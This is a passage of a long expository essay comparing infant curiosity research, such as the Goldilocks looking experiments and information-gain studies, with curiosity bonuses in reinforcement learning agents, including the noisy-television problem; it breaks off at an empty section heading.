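# Where the comparison between infant curiosity and curiosity in artificial agents breaks down

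## Infant curiosity and curiosity bonuses: what is being compared

Curiosity is the drive to find things out for their own sake, and psychologists have studied it in infants for more than half a century. In artificial intelligence, the word also has a narrower use. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, where reward is a number. Some researchers give such agents a curiosity bonus, which is extra reward that the agent computes for itself from how new, surprising or informative its latest observation is. The people who design these bonuses often explain them by comparing them to curiosity in children.

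Infant curiosity and curiosity in artificial agents differ in obvious ways. A baby explores within reach of a caregiver, tires, and lives in rooms that adults have arranged. An agent has none of this unless someone builds it in. We need a fairly exact idea of both kinds of curiosity to tell whether these differences matter for predicting what a curious agent would do.

### Why the comparison is attractive

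The roboticist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer has made perhaps the best case for the comparison. In *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), he describes a baby of eight or nine months who sees a box of sweets on top of some kitchen furniture. The baby cannot stand, does not know what a tool is, and sees chairs as obstacles. If he only tried to get closer to the sweets, he would crawl to the foot of the furniture, stretch out an arm and get no further. He does better to forget the sweets and go back to playing. Some months later he can walk and push a chair around, and getting the box has become manageable.

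Oudeyer takes his robot counterpart from a 2017 experiment by Forestier and colleagues. A humanoid robot sat among objects, including a ball beyond its reach. Its hand could push a joystick that steered a toy crane, and the crane could knock the ball. A reward for moving the ball would have been nearly useless at the start, since most random arm movements miss even the joystick. So the experimenters let the robot set its own goals and spend its time on the ones where it was improving fastest. It first explored moving its hand, then discovered the joystick and then the crane, and within a few hours it was moving the ball.

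In its strongest form, the claim is that infants and curious agents both explore without external reward for a task, turn toward what they cannot yet predict, and gain useful skills as a by-product. Engineers with no particular interest in child development make the same comparison. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) describes a three-year-old happily busy on a playground, for whom college and a job are too far off to guide behavior. *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020) begins with an infant on a parent's lap who loses interest in a motionless ball, a merry-go-round and some rustling leaves, and settles on the parent's face. More recently, *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) describes an agent whose abilities emerge in milestones,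 "as in human babies".

### From Berlyne to the robot on the play mat

In the 1960s, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne grouped novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity under the name "collative variables", because each depends on comparing one piece of information with another, such as what a person sees now with what they expected to see. He also remarked that information theory could describe all of them. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) describes how modellers later took up this suggestion.

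Jerome Kagan's discrepancy hypothesis emphasized mismatch. In 1972 he named the reduction of uncertainty as a primary human motive, and by uncertainty he meant a conflict between two ideas a person holds, or between an idea and an experience. Other psychologists had already argued that people seek an intermediate amount of mismatch. This view persists in the Goldilocks effect, the finding that infants look away soonest from events that are very predictable or very surprising. Oudeyer and colleagues object that a motive to reduce uncertainty does not explain why people sometimes deliberately increase it, and that "intermediate" means little without a specified scale.

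Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the idea into machine learning in 1991. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) credit him with early forms of two bonuses, one that rewards the agent for errors in its predictions and one that rewards it for improving those predictions.

In the 2000s Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan put the second kind into a robot, in an experiment they called the Playground Experiment. They set a four-legged robot on an infant's play mat with two toys they had chosen, an elephant it could bite and a hanging toy it could bash. They also programmed a nearby "adult" robot to imitate the learner's sounds whenever the learner looked at it while vocalising. The learner mostly chose actions whose consequences it was getting better at predicting. Typically it began with random body movements, then tried all sorts of actions on the objects, and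 then narrowed down to the actions that suited each object. It also came to exchange simple sounds with the other robot. Runs with identical starting settings sometimes went through the stages in a different order, which Oudeyer and colleagues liken to differences between individual children.

By this point the comparison had two uses. An engineer borrows from infants to get a program through a video game, and does not much care whether babies really work that way. A developmental scientist builds the program as a theory of how babies work. Twomey and Westermann (2017), in *Curiosity‐based learning in infants*, complain that the computational work is largely agnostic about psychological plausibility, and that many systems have a separate module that gives rewards the modeller has fixed in advance. In their own model of infant looking, curiosity comes from the learning rule itself. A small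 network tries to reproduce each picture it receives, and it chooses the picture for which (i − o) · o(1 − o) is largest. The first factor is the gap between the input i and the network's copy o. The second is greatest when o is 0.5 and close to zero when o is near 0 or 1, so it represents how much the network can still change. They mean this rule as a claim about infants, whereas most curiosity bonuses are not meant that way and can work well in a game even if they are poor models of a baby.

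### How a reinforcement learning agent works

At each time step the agent is in some state s, which covers what its sensors and memory register. It takes an action a, receives a reward r, and finds itself in a new state s′. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy, and learning means changing the policy so that future reward goes up. Distant reward counts for less than immediate reward. The agent maximises

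r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies a hundred steps off is worth about 0.37 now; with γ = 0.999 it is worth about 0.90. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a game up to "game over", and in the usual set-up the sum stops there.

The scheme does not specify where the reward comes from. Designers give the agent a task reward, such as points in a game, for doing what they want. In many settings, an agent that acts at random hardly ever earns this reward, so it has little to learn from. A curiosity bonus gives it another reward to learn from until it starts earning the task reward.

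### Five ways to compute the bonus

Prediction error is the simplest to explain. Pathak and colleagues use

bonus = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ(s′) is a list of numbers that describes the next state, φ̂(s′) is the agent's forecast of that list from its current state and action, the double bars measure the distance between the two, and η sets the scale. The reward grows as the forecast gets worse. They avoided forecasting raw pixels because an agent that did so could collect reward indefinitely by watching leaves in a breeze. Instead, they trained φ on the side task of guessing which action the agent took, given the states before and after. For that task, φ has to register what the agent's actions change but doesn't need to register the leaves.

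A visit-count bonus skips forecasting and keeps a tally:

bonus = 1/√N(s, a)

N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. The hundredth visit pays a tenth of what the first one did. The square root comes from statistics, where uncertainty about an average shrinks in the same way as samples accumulate. In a video game the tally breaks down, because exactly the same screen rarely comes up twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, therefore work with a pseudo-count. They train a model that gives every screen a probability, ρ before the agent sees the screen and ρ′ after it has seen it once more, and calculate

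N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing a screen once more raises its probability from 1 percent to 1.98 percent, the screen was nearly new and N̂ is about 1. If the probability rises only to 1.1 percent, N̂ is about 10. Seeing one screen also raises the counts of similar screens, so a screen can be familiar without having appeared before.

Random network distillation, or RND, gets at novelty by an odd route. Burda and colleagues take a neural network f with random weights, freeze it, and train a second network f̂ to copy its output on whatever the agent observes:

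bonus = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The frozen network's output is meaningless in itself, but the bonus works because the copy matches that output closely where the agent has been and poorly where it has not. To check this, the researchers trained a copy on images of handwritten zeros mixed with a varying number of images of another digit. The copy's error on new images of that digit was smaller when it had trained on more examples of it.

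Burda and colleagues point out that a forecast can fail because the agent has seen too few similar cases, because the outcome is random, because the model is too simple or lacks needed information, or because training has not found the best model available. Only the first of these causes is novelty. Randomness produces the noisy television problem, in which an agent rewarded for prediction error stays with a source of pure noise that it can never learn to predict. RND avoids errors from randomness and from too simple a model, since the frozen target network always gives the same output for the same input and the copy can in principle match it. The RND bonus can still be inconsistent, and *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses this by sampling the target's output from a normal distribution.

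A disagreement bonus needs several models. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train five, each from its own random starting point and on its own random sample of the agent's experience, and pay for the spread among their forecasts:

bonus = average over the models of ‖fₖ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

where fₖ is one model's forecast and f̄ is the mean of all five. On familiar ground the models agree. Given enough pure noise they also come to agree, because each settles on the same average guess, and the bonus dies away although every single forecast is still wrong. The next state s′ does not appear in the formula at all. The agent can work out this bonus before it acts, so the payment is for ignorance it can see coming, whereas a prediction-error bonus pays for a surprise after the event.

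Learning progress, the quantity behind the Playground Experiment, is the drop in error from one experience to the next:

bonus = eₙ − eₙ₊₁

This bonus gives no reward for what the agent has mastered or for what it cannot learn. In an example from Oudeyer and colleagues, watching how her own arm commands move her hand, which is hard to predict at first but learnable, should hold an infant's attention longer than walls that never move or the colour of the next car to pass the window. Of the five bonuses, this one arguably most resembles a child's interest, but it has also been the hardest to compute. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no feasible way to measure it. Three years later Kim and colleagues proposed a version that they say scales to large problems.

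The five are more closely related than their names suggest. Information gain, a common measure of learning progress, is how far one observation shifts a model's beliefs. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of models, it is never more than 1/N̂. They also cite an earlier result by Kolter and Ng that a bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/N cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent explores too little.

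### Adding the bonus to the task reward

Most designs simply add the two. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, write the sum as

total reward = task reward + β × curiosity bonus

with β a positive number that the designers choose. In their Atari experiments Bellemare and colleagues set β to 0.05 and added 0.01 to the pseudo-count so as never to divide by zero. A screen with a pseudo-count of zero then pays 0.5, a screen with a count of 1 pays about 0.05, and one with a count of 100 pays 0.005. Put that next to the discounting above. Suppose the agent can have either a brand-new screen on the next step or a task reward of 1 that lies a hundred steps away, but not both. With γ = 0.999 the task reward is worth more, and with γ = 0.99 the new screen is.

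A curiosity bonus can lower an agent's score. Ali Taïga and colleagues tested several bonuses on five mostly easy Atari games, using the same learning algorithm throughout. On four of the five games, the agent with the visit-count bonus did worse than one that usually took the best-known action and occasionally a random one.

Burda and colleagues estimate future task reward and future bonus separately before adding them, so they can stop counting task reward at game over but keep counting the bonus into the next game. They justify this with the example of a player called Alice, who is attempting a tricky jump toward what may be a secret room. If bonuses after a game over didn't count, she would play too cautiously, even though all she loses by dying is the time it takes to replay the opening. Counting task reward across games would be a mistake, since an agent could collect some early points,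 die on purpose and repeat.

### What holds an infant in

An infant's exploration has four constraints that appear in none of these formulas.

Attachment is an infant's bond with a caregiver, which shows when the infant is distressed and seeks to be close to them. The caregiver also serves as a secure base that the infant leaves to explore and then returns to.

Social referencing means using another person's emotional signals to decide what to do in an uncertain situation. A baby who sees a strange toy may look to a parent's face before reaching for the toy or backing away.

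Bodily fatigue ends an infant's bout of exploration even if something interesting remains. A program has no equivalent of fatigue unless its designer adds one.

Scaffolding means arranging a learner's surroundings and tasks to suit its ability. Caregivers do much of this, but the infant's physical limits also contribute, since a baby who cannot crawl encounters only what is within reach.

The contrast usually drawn from this list, that infants are bounded and bonuses are unbounded, needs testing on both sides. "Unbounded" is ambiguous. Under the visit-count formula, the bonus for any one state falls toward zero, but the running total keeps growing, and after ten thousand visits it is about 199 times the first bonus. Discounting caps the total, so with γ = 0.99, bonuses of at most 1 per step can never have a discounted total above 100. Burda and colleagues observe that the RND bonus also disappears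 over time. A supply of new states can still keep an agent exploring, and that supply depends on the world as much as on the formula. An infant's secure base is a place to set out from, and it might lengthen exploration as easily as shorten it.

A constraint can change what the learner pursues, how long it keeps at it, or how much damage it risks on the way, and it can change one of these without changing the others. A tired baby may stop early without wanting anything different, and a parent's alarmed face may steer a baby around a hazard without changing its interests. Similarly, in Alice's case, letting the bonus continue past game over doesn't change how novelty is defined, but the agent loses less by making a fatal jump.

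## What infants look at: the hidden-object experiments

To judge what a caregiver or tiredness adds to an infant's curiosity, we first need to know what infants attend to when neither has much influence. Laboratory studies of looking come close to showing this. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) sat 7- and 8-month-olds on a parent's lap in front of a screen. To limit the parent's influence, they had the parent wear a visor and headphones playing music, look down, and not interact with the baby.

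### Toys behind boxes

In their first experiment, each display had one patterned box and one familiar object, such as a toy fire truck behind a box with blue polka dots. The box repeatedly opened for a second and closed for a second. The object was always there the first time the box opened. After that, it appeared with a fixed probability, which varied between displays from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. There were 42 displays, two for every probability, each with a different box and object. A display ended when the infant looked off the screen for more than a second, or after a minute. The results come from 42 infants. The researchers excluded two others because one was too fussy and the other fell asleep within the first few trials.

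Earlier researchers had mostly judged for themselves how complex a picture was. That made a preference for the middle hard to test, because they could always decide after the fact that a picture babies ignored had been too simple or too complex. Kidd and colleagues wanted a number for every single reveal that did not depend on how infants reacted to it. They got it from an ideal learner, a statistical model that counts what has happened so far and turns the counts into probabilities. With one box, the calculation comes down to

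P(event) = (times the event has happened + 1) / (reveals so far + 2)

surprise = −log₂ P(event)

The extra 1 and 2 represent a starting assumption that the truck is as likely to be there as not. Surprise is measured in bits, with 1 bit for a fair coin flip and another for each further halving of the probability. The researchers call this quantity complexity, but it doesn't measure how intricate the picture is. The same truck can be very surprising or hardly surprising at all, depending on what came before it.

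Suppose the truck is there on the first four reveals. On the fifth, it can be there again or be gone.

| Reveal | Behind the box | Probability beforehand | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | truck | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | truck | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| 3 | truck | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| 4 | truck | 4/5 | 0.32 |
| 5 | truck | 5/6 | 0.26 |
| 5 (alternative) | nothing | 1/6 | 2.58 |

By this point, no event in the display would be moderately surprising, but a more mixed display can still produce one. If the truck has been there twice and missing once, an empty box on the fourth reveal has a probability of 2/5 and carries 1.32 bits.

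Infants were least likely to look away from events with about 1.25 bits of surprise, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 42 percent. They were more likely to look away from events that were much less or much more surprising, so the chance of looking away forms a U-shaped curve when plotted against surprise.

The U could have been a side effect of timing. Extreme values tend to come late in a display, because it takes several reveals to build a strong expectation, and a baby may stay for the first few reveals just because the box is new. Kidd and colleagues therefore used Cox regression, which medical statisticians use to find out what predicts death, to find out what predicted looking away while allowing for infants' general tendency to look away as a display goes on. A positive coefficient on the important term, surprise squared, means that infants become more likely to look away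 as surprise rises above or falls below the average.

In Experiment 1 the coefficient was 0.052 (p = 0.049), so a rise of one standard deviation in squared surprise made looking away about 5 percent more likely. The researchers describe this effect as "relatively small, though statistically reliable", but a p-value that close to 0.05 is weak support for calling it reliable. The regression also had no terms for individual infants, although each infant contributed many trials, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

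Experiment 2 gives the U much better support. Thirty infants watched three boxes at once, each with its own object, and every two seconds one of the objects popped up. In the non-transitional model, which ignores the order of events, the coefficient on squared surprise was 0.269 (p = 0.013), an increase of about 31 percent per standard deviation. The U was lopsided, in that infants were more likely to look away from a very predictable event than from a very surprising one equally far from the average. A second model, which predicted each event from the object that had just appeared, gave a larger coefficient of 0.356. In a regression that included both measures of surprise, only the second predicted looking away, which suggests that the infants had learned which object tended to follow which.

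### Other explanations of the same looking

In an influential 1988 account, more than two decades before the box experiments, Hunter and Ames proposed that infants who have only partly taken in a picture prefer it to a new one, because there is still more to take in. Once they have finished with it, they prefer the new one. This switch comes sooner for older infants and for simpler pictures.

The U-shaped curve can produce both preferences too. If the familiar and the new picture are both on the dull side of the curve, the infant looks longer at the new one, and if both are on the overwhelming side, the infant looks longer at the familiar one. So a preference for the familiar picture doesn't show on its own which account is right. Hunter and Ames's account is also hard to test because it gives no measure of how much an infant has taken in. According to *Making Sense of Infant Familiarity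 and Novelty Responses to Words*, the speed of the switch from preferring the familiar to preferring the new probably varies between infants as well. Almost any result can therefore be matched to some point in that switch.

Infants may also turn away from both extremes because neither offers much learning progress. *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning* (Poli, Serino and colleagues, 2020) tested this explanation against one based on surprise. Eight-month-olds saw a shape in the middle of a screen vanish and reappear in one of the four quarters. In each sequence of up to 15 trials, it reappeared in one particular quarter 100, 80 or 60 percent of the time. The sequence stopped if the infant looked away for more than a second. The task comes up again in *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (de Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up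 of the same children.

For each trial the researchers calculated the information gain, here the shift in an ideal learner's probabilities for the four quarters:

information gain = sum over the quarters of p′ · log₂(p′/p)

where p is a quarter's probability before the trial and p′ its probability afterwards. This can come apart from surprise. Take the same counting rule as before, now with four possible events. At the start every quarter has a probability of 25 percent. The shape appears at the top left, which carries 2 bits of surprise. The top left goes up to 40 percent, the others drop to 20, and the information gain is about 0.08 bits. Now let the shape come back at the top left six more times and then jump to another quarter. The jump carries 3.46 bits of surprise, but the information gain is only about 0.04 bits, because one odd trial does little to a forecast built on seven. Had the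 shape stayed where it was, the gain would have been about 0.002.

In the original study, information gain was a better predictor of looking than surprise or predictability. de Boer and colleagues added infants who had done the same task for another study, bringing the total to 90, of whom 60 were in the final sample. These infants looked longer at trials with more information gain (p = 0.002), while surprise had no significant effect (p = 0.37). They also looked longer when the sequence so far had been less predictable. Many of the infants were also in the original study, so this is a reanalysis with extra data, not an independent replication. The infants did learn something during the task, since their eyes reached the shape about 180 milliseconds sooner when it appeared in its usual quarter.

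de Boer and colleagues also cite evidence that how fast a baby habituates is related to how fast the baby processes information, but not to how strongly information gain affects the baby's looking. So a baby who tires quickly of a repeated picture isn't necessarily more or less curious than one who keeps staring. The link with later ability in their title is less secure. A flexible statistical model connected infants' sensitivity to information gain with their IQ at three and a half, but the straight-line model that the researchers had registered in advance found no connection.

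A more recent rational model of habituation addresses something the Goldilocks curve does not explain, which is why a baby looks at one picture for many seconds instead of taking it in at once. The model assumes that each moment of looking gives only a noisy sample of the picture. After every sample, the simulated infant estimates how much information the next one is likely to bring and compares that with a fixed amount available from looking elsewhere. The expected gain from looking at the same picture shrinks as samples add up, so the model predicts that interest in a repeated picture declines steadily and that infants learning about a single thing never go through a phase of preferring the familiar.

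The researchers who built the model tested this over video calls with 103 infants aged 7 to 10 months. Each infant saw an animated animal up to nine times, then either the same animal or a new one. The more often infants had seen an animal, the less they looked at it, and after eight or nine showings they looked longer at a new animal. They did not look longer at the familiar animal after any number of showings. A preference for medium surprise should also put a bend in the looking times as showings add up, but the researchers found no sign of one.

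They then compared rules for when the simulated infant stops looking. A rule based on the information the simulated infant expected to gain matched the real infants about as well as one based on the information it had just gained. A rule based on surprise was a worse match for both the infants and 470 adults who did a similar task.

The comparison only covered versions of one model, though. Neither Hunter and Ames's account nor the Goldilocks curve specifies how an infant decides to stop looking, so the researchers couldn't test either against their own model. The surprise rule that lost assumed that more surprise means more looking. Its failure is evidence against the idea that infants simply seek surprise, but it doesn't rule out a preference for intermediate surprise when toys keep appearing and disappearing, as in the box experiments.

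### What ManyBabies 5 set out to test

ManyBabies is an international network of laboratories that pool their participants to get samples no single laboratory could recruit. *ManyBabies 5* describes a planned test of Hunter and Ames's account with at least 1,280 infants aged 3 to 15 months. Each infant would look at an unfamiliar image, either a computer-generated creature or a repeating geometric pattern, for 5, 10 or 15 seconds. The image would then appear next to a new one, and the researchers would measure the share of looking time the infant gave the new one. They predicted that this share would be larger after longer exposure to the first image, in older infants, and for simpler images.

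No results seem to be out as of October 2026. The original plan was to finish collecting data in mid-2024, but Lancaster University lists its own *ManyBabies 5* project as running from May 2025 to August 2026.

Even a clear result on the first prediction might not favor Hunter and Ames over the rational habituation model, which also predicts that infants will be drawn more to the new image as familiarization increases, because the old image has less left to teach them. The accounts differ on infants who have seen an image for only 5 seconds. Hunter and Ames allow these infants to look mostly at that same image, but the rational model does not. A large sample would help to show whether they do. However, *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), which reviews ten years of ManyBabies projects, concludes that some infant findings replicate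 well and others don't, and that the methods have limitations that larger samples alone cannot resolve.

### Too much surprise

All of this evidence is about where babies look, whereas a curiosity bonus rewards whatever an agent does. Looking longer at something doesn't always lead to acting on it. In *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026) gave monkeys a touchscreen with two buttons and no food reward. Each button made a puppet pop up from behind a hedge, and the buttons differed in how unpredictable the puppet's position was.

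The monkeys chose the moderately unpredictable button more often than they did in sessions without a puppet, by 9.6 percentage points when the alternative was very predictable and by 13.5 points when it was close to random. They were also quicker to press the moderate button again. This suggests that a preference for moderate unpredictability can guide actions as well as gaze, at least in monkeys. But the first experiment had only eight monkeys and the second only five, and in the first the preference appeared only in comparison with the sessions without a puppet.

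If the infants' curve does carry over to action, it differs from a prediction-error bonus only at high surprise. When the truck is there yet again, an agent receives almost no bonus and the infant looks away. In Kidd and colleagues' experiments, very high surprise also made infants more likely to look away, whereas a prediction-error bonus keeps rising. For an agent whose bonus equals its surprise in bits, the bonus for the empty box after four trucks is 2.58, about twice that for the empty box in the mixed display. After ten trucks in a row it would be 3.58. The squared-error bonus of Pathak and colleagues doesn't fall at high surprise either, which leads to the noisy television problem.

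A designer can, however, pick a different formula. A learning-progress bonus, for example, also falls off when events are very predictable or very unpredictable. Suppose the truck appears in a box at random half the time. After a hundred reveals, fifty of them with the truck, the next reveal still carries 1 bit of surprise, so an agent rewarded for surprise has as much reason to watch as it had at the start. But the information gain from that reveal is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit, so an agent rewarded for learning has almost no reason to keep watching.

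The same box shows why a designer shouldn't just copy the infants' curve. Its one bit of surprise is close to the 1.25 bits that infants liked best in Experiment 1, so an agent rewarded for moderate surprise would avoid wilder noise but could watch this random box indefinitely. Only 2.4 percent of the trials in that experiment ran for the full minute, so something besides the surprise of the moment must have helped to end the infants' looks. They may have had little left to learn or, as the shorter looks in later trials of Experiment 2 suggest, they may have been getting tired.

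A learning-progress bonus doesn't reproduce the curve exactly either. It gives a large reward for a very surprising event if the agent can learn from it, whereas on the curve, infants turn away from very surprising events simply because they are so surprising. Infants may behave more like an agent with this bonus than the curve implies. de Boer and colleagues mention studies in which infants look longer at toys that seem to defy gravity, and they object that a preference for medium complexity doesn't account for the appeal of new things that look very complex at first. Either way, an agent can lose interest in noise, as infants seem to, without a caregiver or a body that tires.

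## What curious agents pursue in mazes and games

When an agent receives a curiosity bonus and no task reward, the bonus and the environment determine what it pursues. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran curious agents in 54 simulated environments, nearly all without any task reward. The environments were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two tasks with simulated robots and two versions of a 3D maze. Researchers have since designed better bonuses, but they still test them for the fault this study demonstrated, in which the agent gets stuck on a source of noise.

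### Games without a score

The bonus was the agent's error in predicting a description of the next screen. Using raw pixels as the description worked badly in every environment, probably because small irrelevant details made up most of the error. The output of a frozen random network worked well, and so did the features that a network learns by guessing which action the agent took.

Burda and colleagues also had to keep the agent from learning about the score through the signal that ends a game. Because that signal cuts off the agent's sum of future rewards, it can act much like a task reward. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a fixed reward of 1 for every moment alive is enough to produce a high score, because staying alive means hitting the ball. A fixed negative reward would make the agent end the game as fast as it could. The curiosity bonus is a squared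 error, which is never negative, so an agent whose bonuses stop at death has a reason to survive whether or not it meets anything new.

So they removed the signal. Losing the last life then only returned the agent to the opening screen, and the bonuses continued. The agents still tended to avoid dying, because they had seen the opening so often that they could predict it well and earned little there.

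The agents often raised the score without ever receiving it. Agents using the action-guessing features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75 percent of the Atari games, and those using the random network did so in 70 percent. Random play is easy to beat, but in some games the scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score itself. In Breakout, for example, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the ball knocks more of them out, so an agent that pursues unfamiliar patterns collects points along the way. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

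In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent could do worse than random play. Burda and colleagues think seeking novelty often raises the score because game designers lead players from one new thing to the next. When scoring points doesn't lead to anything new, the curiosity bonus gives the agent no reason to score them.

In Breakout, an agent that pursues new brick patterns behaves much like one that pursues points, but in Pong the two behave differently. As training went on in ordinary Pong, the games became longer while the points levelled off, and the researchers concluded that the agent was maximising the number of bounces. When they had curiosity-driven agents control both paddles, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator, the program that runs the old game on a modern computer. The game began to cycle through background colours at random and no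 longer responded to the agents' actions.

### A television in the maze

The noisy television problem should affect even an agent with a perfect model of the world, since the most random events would still give it the highest reward. Burda and colleagues had not noticed the problem in their games, so they built a test for it.

The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the room farthest from the goal. Here the agents also had a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. No agent ever found the goal with that reward alone, but with the curiosity bonus added, the agents typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random.

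The television slowed learning drastically, whichever of the two descriptions the agent used. In some runs the agents eventually reached the goal consistently if they trained for long enough. An agent without a task reward would have had even less to draw it away from the television. The action-guessing features can filter out noise such as leaves in a breeze, but they have to register the picture changing, because a new channel is strong evidence that the agent pressed the button.

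Games can also contain distractions like this television that nobody put there on purpose. In their work on RND, Burda and colleagues ran a prediction-error agent in Montezuma's Revenge, a game set in underground rooms, using a version that sometimes repeats the player's last action at random. By the end of training, the agent was going back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it could not predict whether its next step would take it across, and practice could not improve its predictions because the repeats were random. Its mean score was 400, compared with 8,152 for the RND agent.

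*How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) reports another case, found in videos of an earlier curious agent playing Bank Heist. The player drives around mazes robbing banks, and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves one maze for the next. The agent kept driving in and out of mazes, dropping dynamite. It could not predict where the banks would reappear or when the dynamite would explode.

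A curious agent can get stuck even on something that isn't random. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm handling a bunch of keys. The keys obey ordinary mechanics, but each one's position is so hard to predict that the arm could keep playing with them and never try another object.

### Paying for something other than error

The television can still distract an RND agent, even though the frozen network adds no randomness of its own. The television rarely shows the same picture twice, so the copy has to match the frozen network's output on pictures it has never seen. Even a screen of a hundred black or white dots has more than 10³⁰ possible pictures.

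*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares several bonuses in a world where half the locations display random patterns. When RND received the patterns as input, the agent fell into the trap much as it did with plain prediction error. When RND received only the agent's location, the agent avoided the trap because locations, unlike random patterns, become familiar. But late in training it still spent only about 53 percent of its time in the predictable half. This version of RND gives the same bonus for a little-visited location whether or not there is anything to learn there.

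The disagreement bonus has a better justification, since models that have all seen enough noise settle on the same average guess. In the simplest case, five models each average their own n independent draws from noise with a variance of 0.5. The expected spread among them is then 0.4/n, which is 0.04 after ten draws and 0.0004 after a thousand. Neural networks that predict whole images don't average so neatly and can take much longer to agree. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that the disagreement bonus worked well with a noisy television in a simple grid world. It did badly in Super Mario Bros., and considerably worse when the television showed random pixels than when it showed random photographs.

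Their own repair keeps prediction error but subtracts the part that no learning could remove. A network makes two forecasts, one of the next observation and one of how far the observation is likely to stray from that forecast:

bonus = squared prediction error − w × predicted noise

where w is a weight that the designers choose. At first the television is surprising and pays well. Once the network has learned to expect a large error there, the two terms roughly cancel.

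In the grid world, the television was an action that filled about half of the agent's next observation with random numbers. When this action was available, agents using plain prediction error or RND reached far fewer new states, but the corrected bonus was almost unaffected. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, where the agents trained on their bonuses alone, RND and the action-guessing features did better than the corrected bonus without a television but worse with one. In Bank Heist, one version of the corrected agent learned that the police would not chase it if it robbed no banks, and it travelled through the mazes in very long games, although it stopped exploring in one of its five runs.

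Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the subtraction is not guaranteed to separate removable from irremovable error cleanly, and that noise estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar territory, where a curious agent goes. The results also depend on a setting that controls how readily the network attributes its errors to noise. With the television present, the agent found 92 new states at the value they chose for the grid world, but only 5 when the network attributed errors to noise ten times less readily. In the grid world, they also clipped the bonus to between 0 and 1 to compensate for cases in which the network predicted too much noise.

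### Learning progress on a larger scale

A learning-progress bonus rewards the agent when its prediction error falls, so neither the television nor the bunch of keys should hold its attention for long. But a real fall in error is hard to measure. If the agent's forecast of the television is off by 0.7 on one visit and by 0.3 on the next, just because the second picture happened to be easier to predict, the agent is rewarded as if it had learned something. *Curiosity-Critic* reports that an early bonus of this kind, from Schmidhuber's work in 1991, compares single samples and so gives false rewards for noise. In the paper's tests, an agent with that bonus could do worse than one wandering at random.

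Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, replace the single earlier error with an average. They train a second network to predict how large the forecasting network's error would have been before its latest update:

bonus = expected error before the update − actual error after it

with both errors on a logarithmic scale. On the television, the second network learns to expect large errors, the forecasting network goes on making them, and the difference is about zero. Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how errors relate to probabilities, this bonus is zero exactly when the model has gained no information. Real environments need not satisfy those assumptions, so the experiments matter more.

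In a test with handwritten digits, a 0 was always followed by the same 0, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The learning-progress bonus fell to zero for both pairs after about 150 training steps. The bonus of Mavor-Parker and colleagues took about 400 steps to do so and was higher for the random pair until then, so an agent using it would have watched noise for a while. Another bonus, which rewards observations for being unlike earlier ones, stayed higher for the random pair throughout the test.

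Results are more mixed in Mountain Car, a driving task in which the agent steers a car in a valley. Hou and colleagues divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers.

| Bonus | Bins visited without noise (%) | Bins visited with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
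| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Prediction error, action-guessing features | 90.9 | 12.8 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Prediction error minus predicted noise | 33.0 | 13.2 |

Learning progress lost the least when noise was added, but without noise it covered clearly less ground than disagreement. Its six-point lead with noise is uncertain, because each method had only five runs and its own results had a standard deviation of nearly 15 points. The result in the last row is also much weaker than the original experiments with that bonus would suggest. Hou and colleagues ran the competing methods on a new task, and a method that needs careful tuning can easily do poorly when other researchers test it.

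In a 3D maze with 2,176 states, the learning-progress agent visited the most states in both noisy conditions, one with a wall of flickering pixels and the other with an idle action that produced random photographs. Without noise, a rival agent visited slightly more. In Montezuma's Revenge, the learning-progress agent earned a substantial score within 20 million steps, whereas RND needed 50 million. These results show that an agent can learn from images and ignore a source of noise without being told which parts of its world are noisy, though they don't show that noise is harmless in general.

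### Is a curiosity bonus unbounded?

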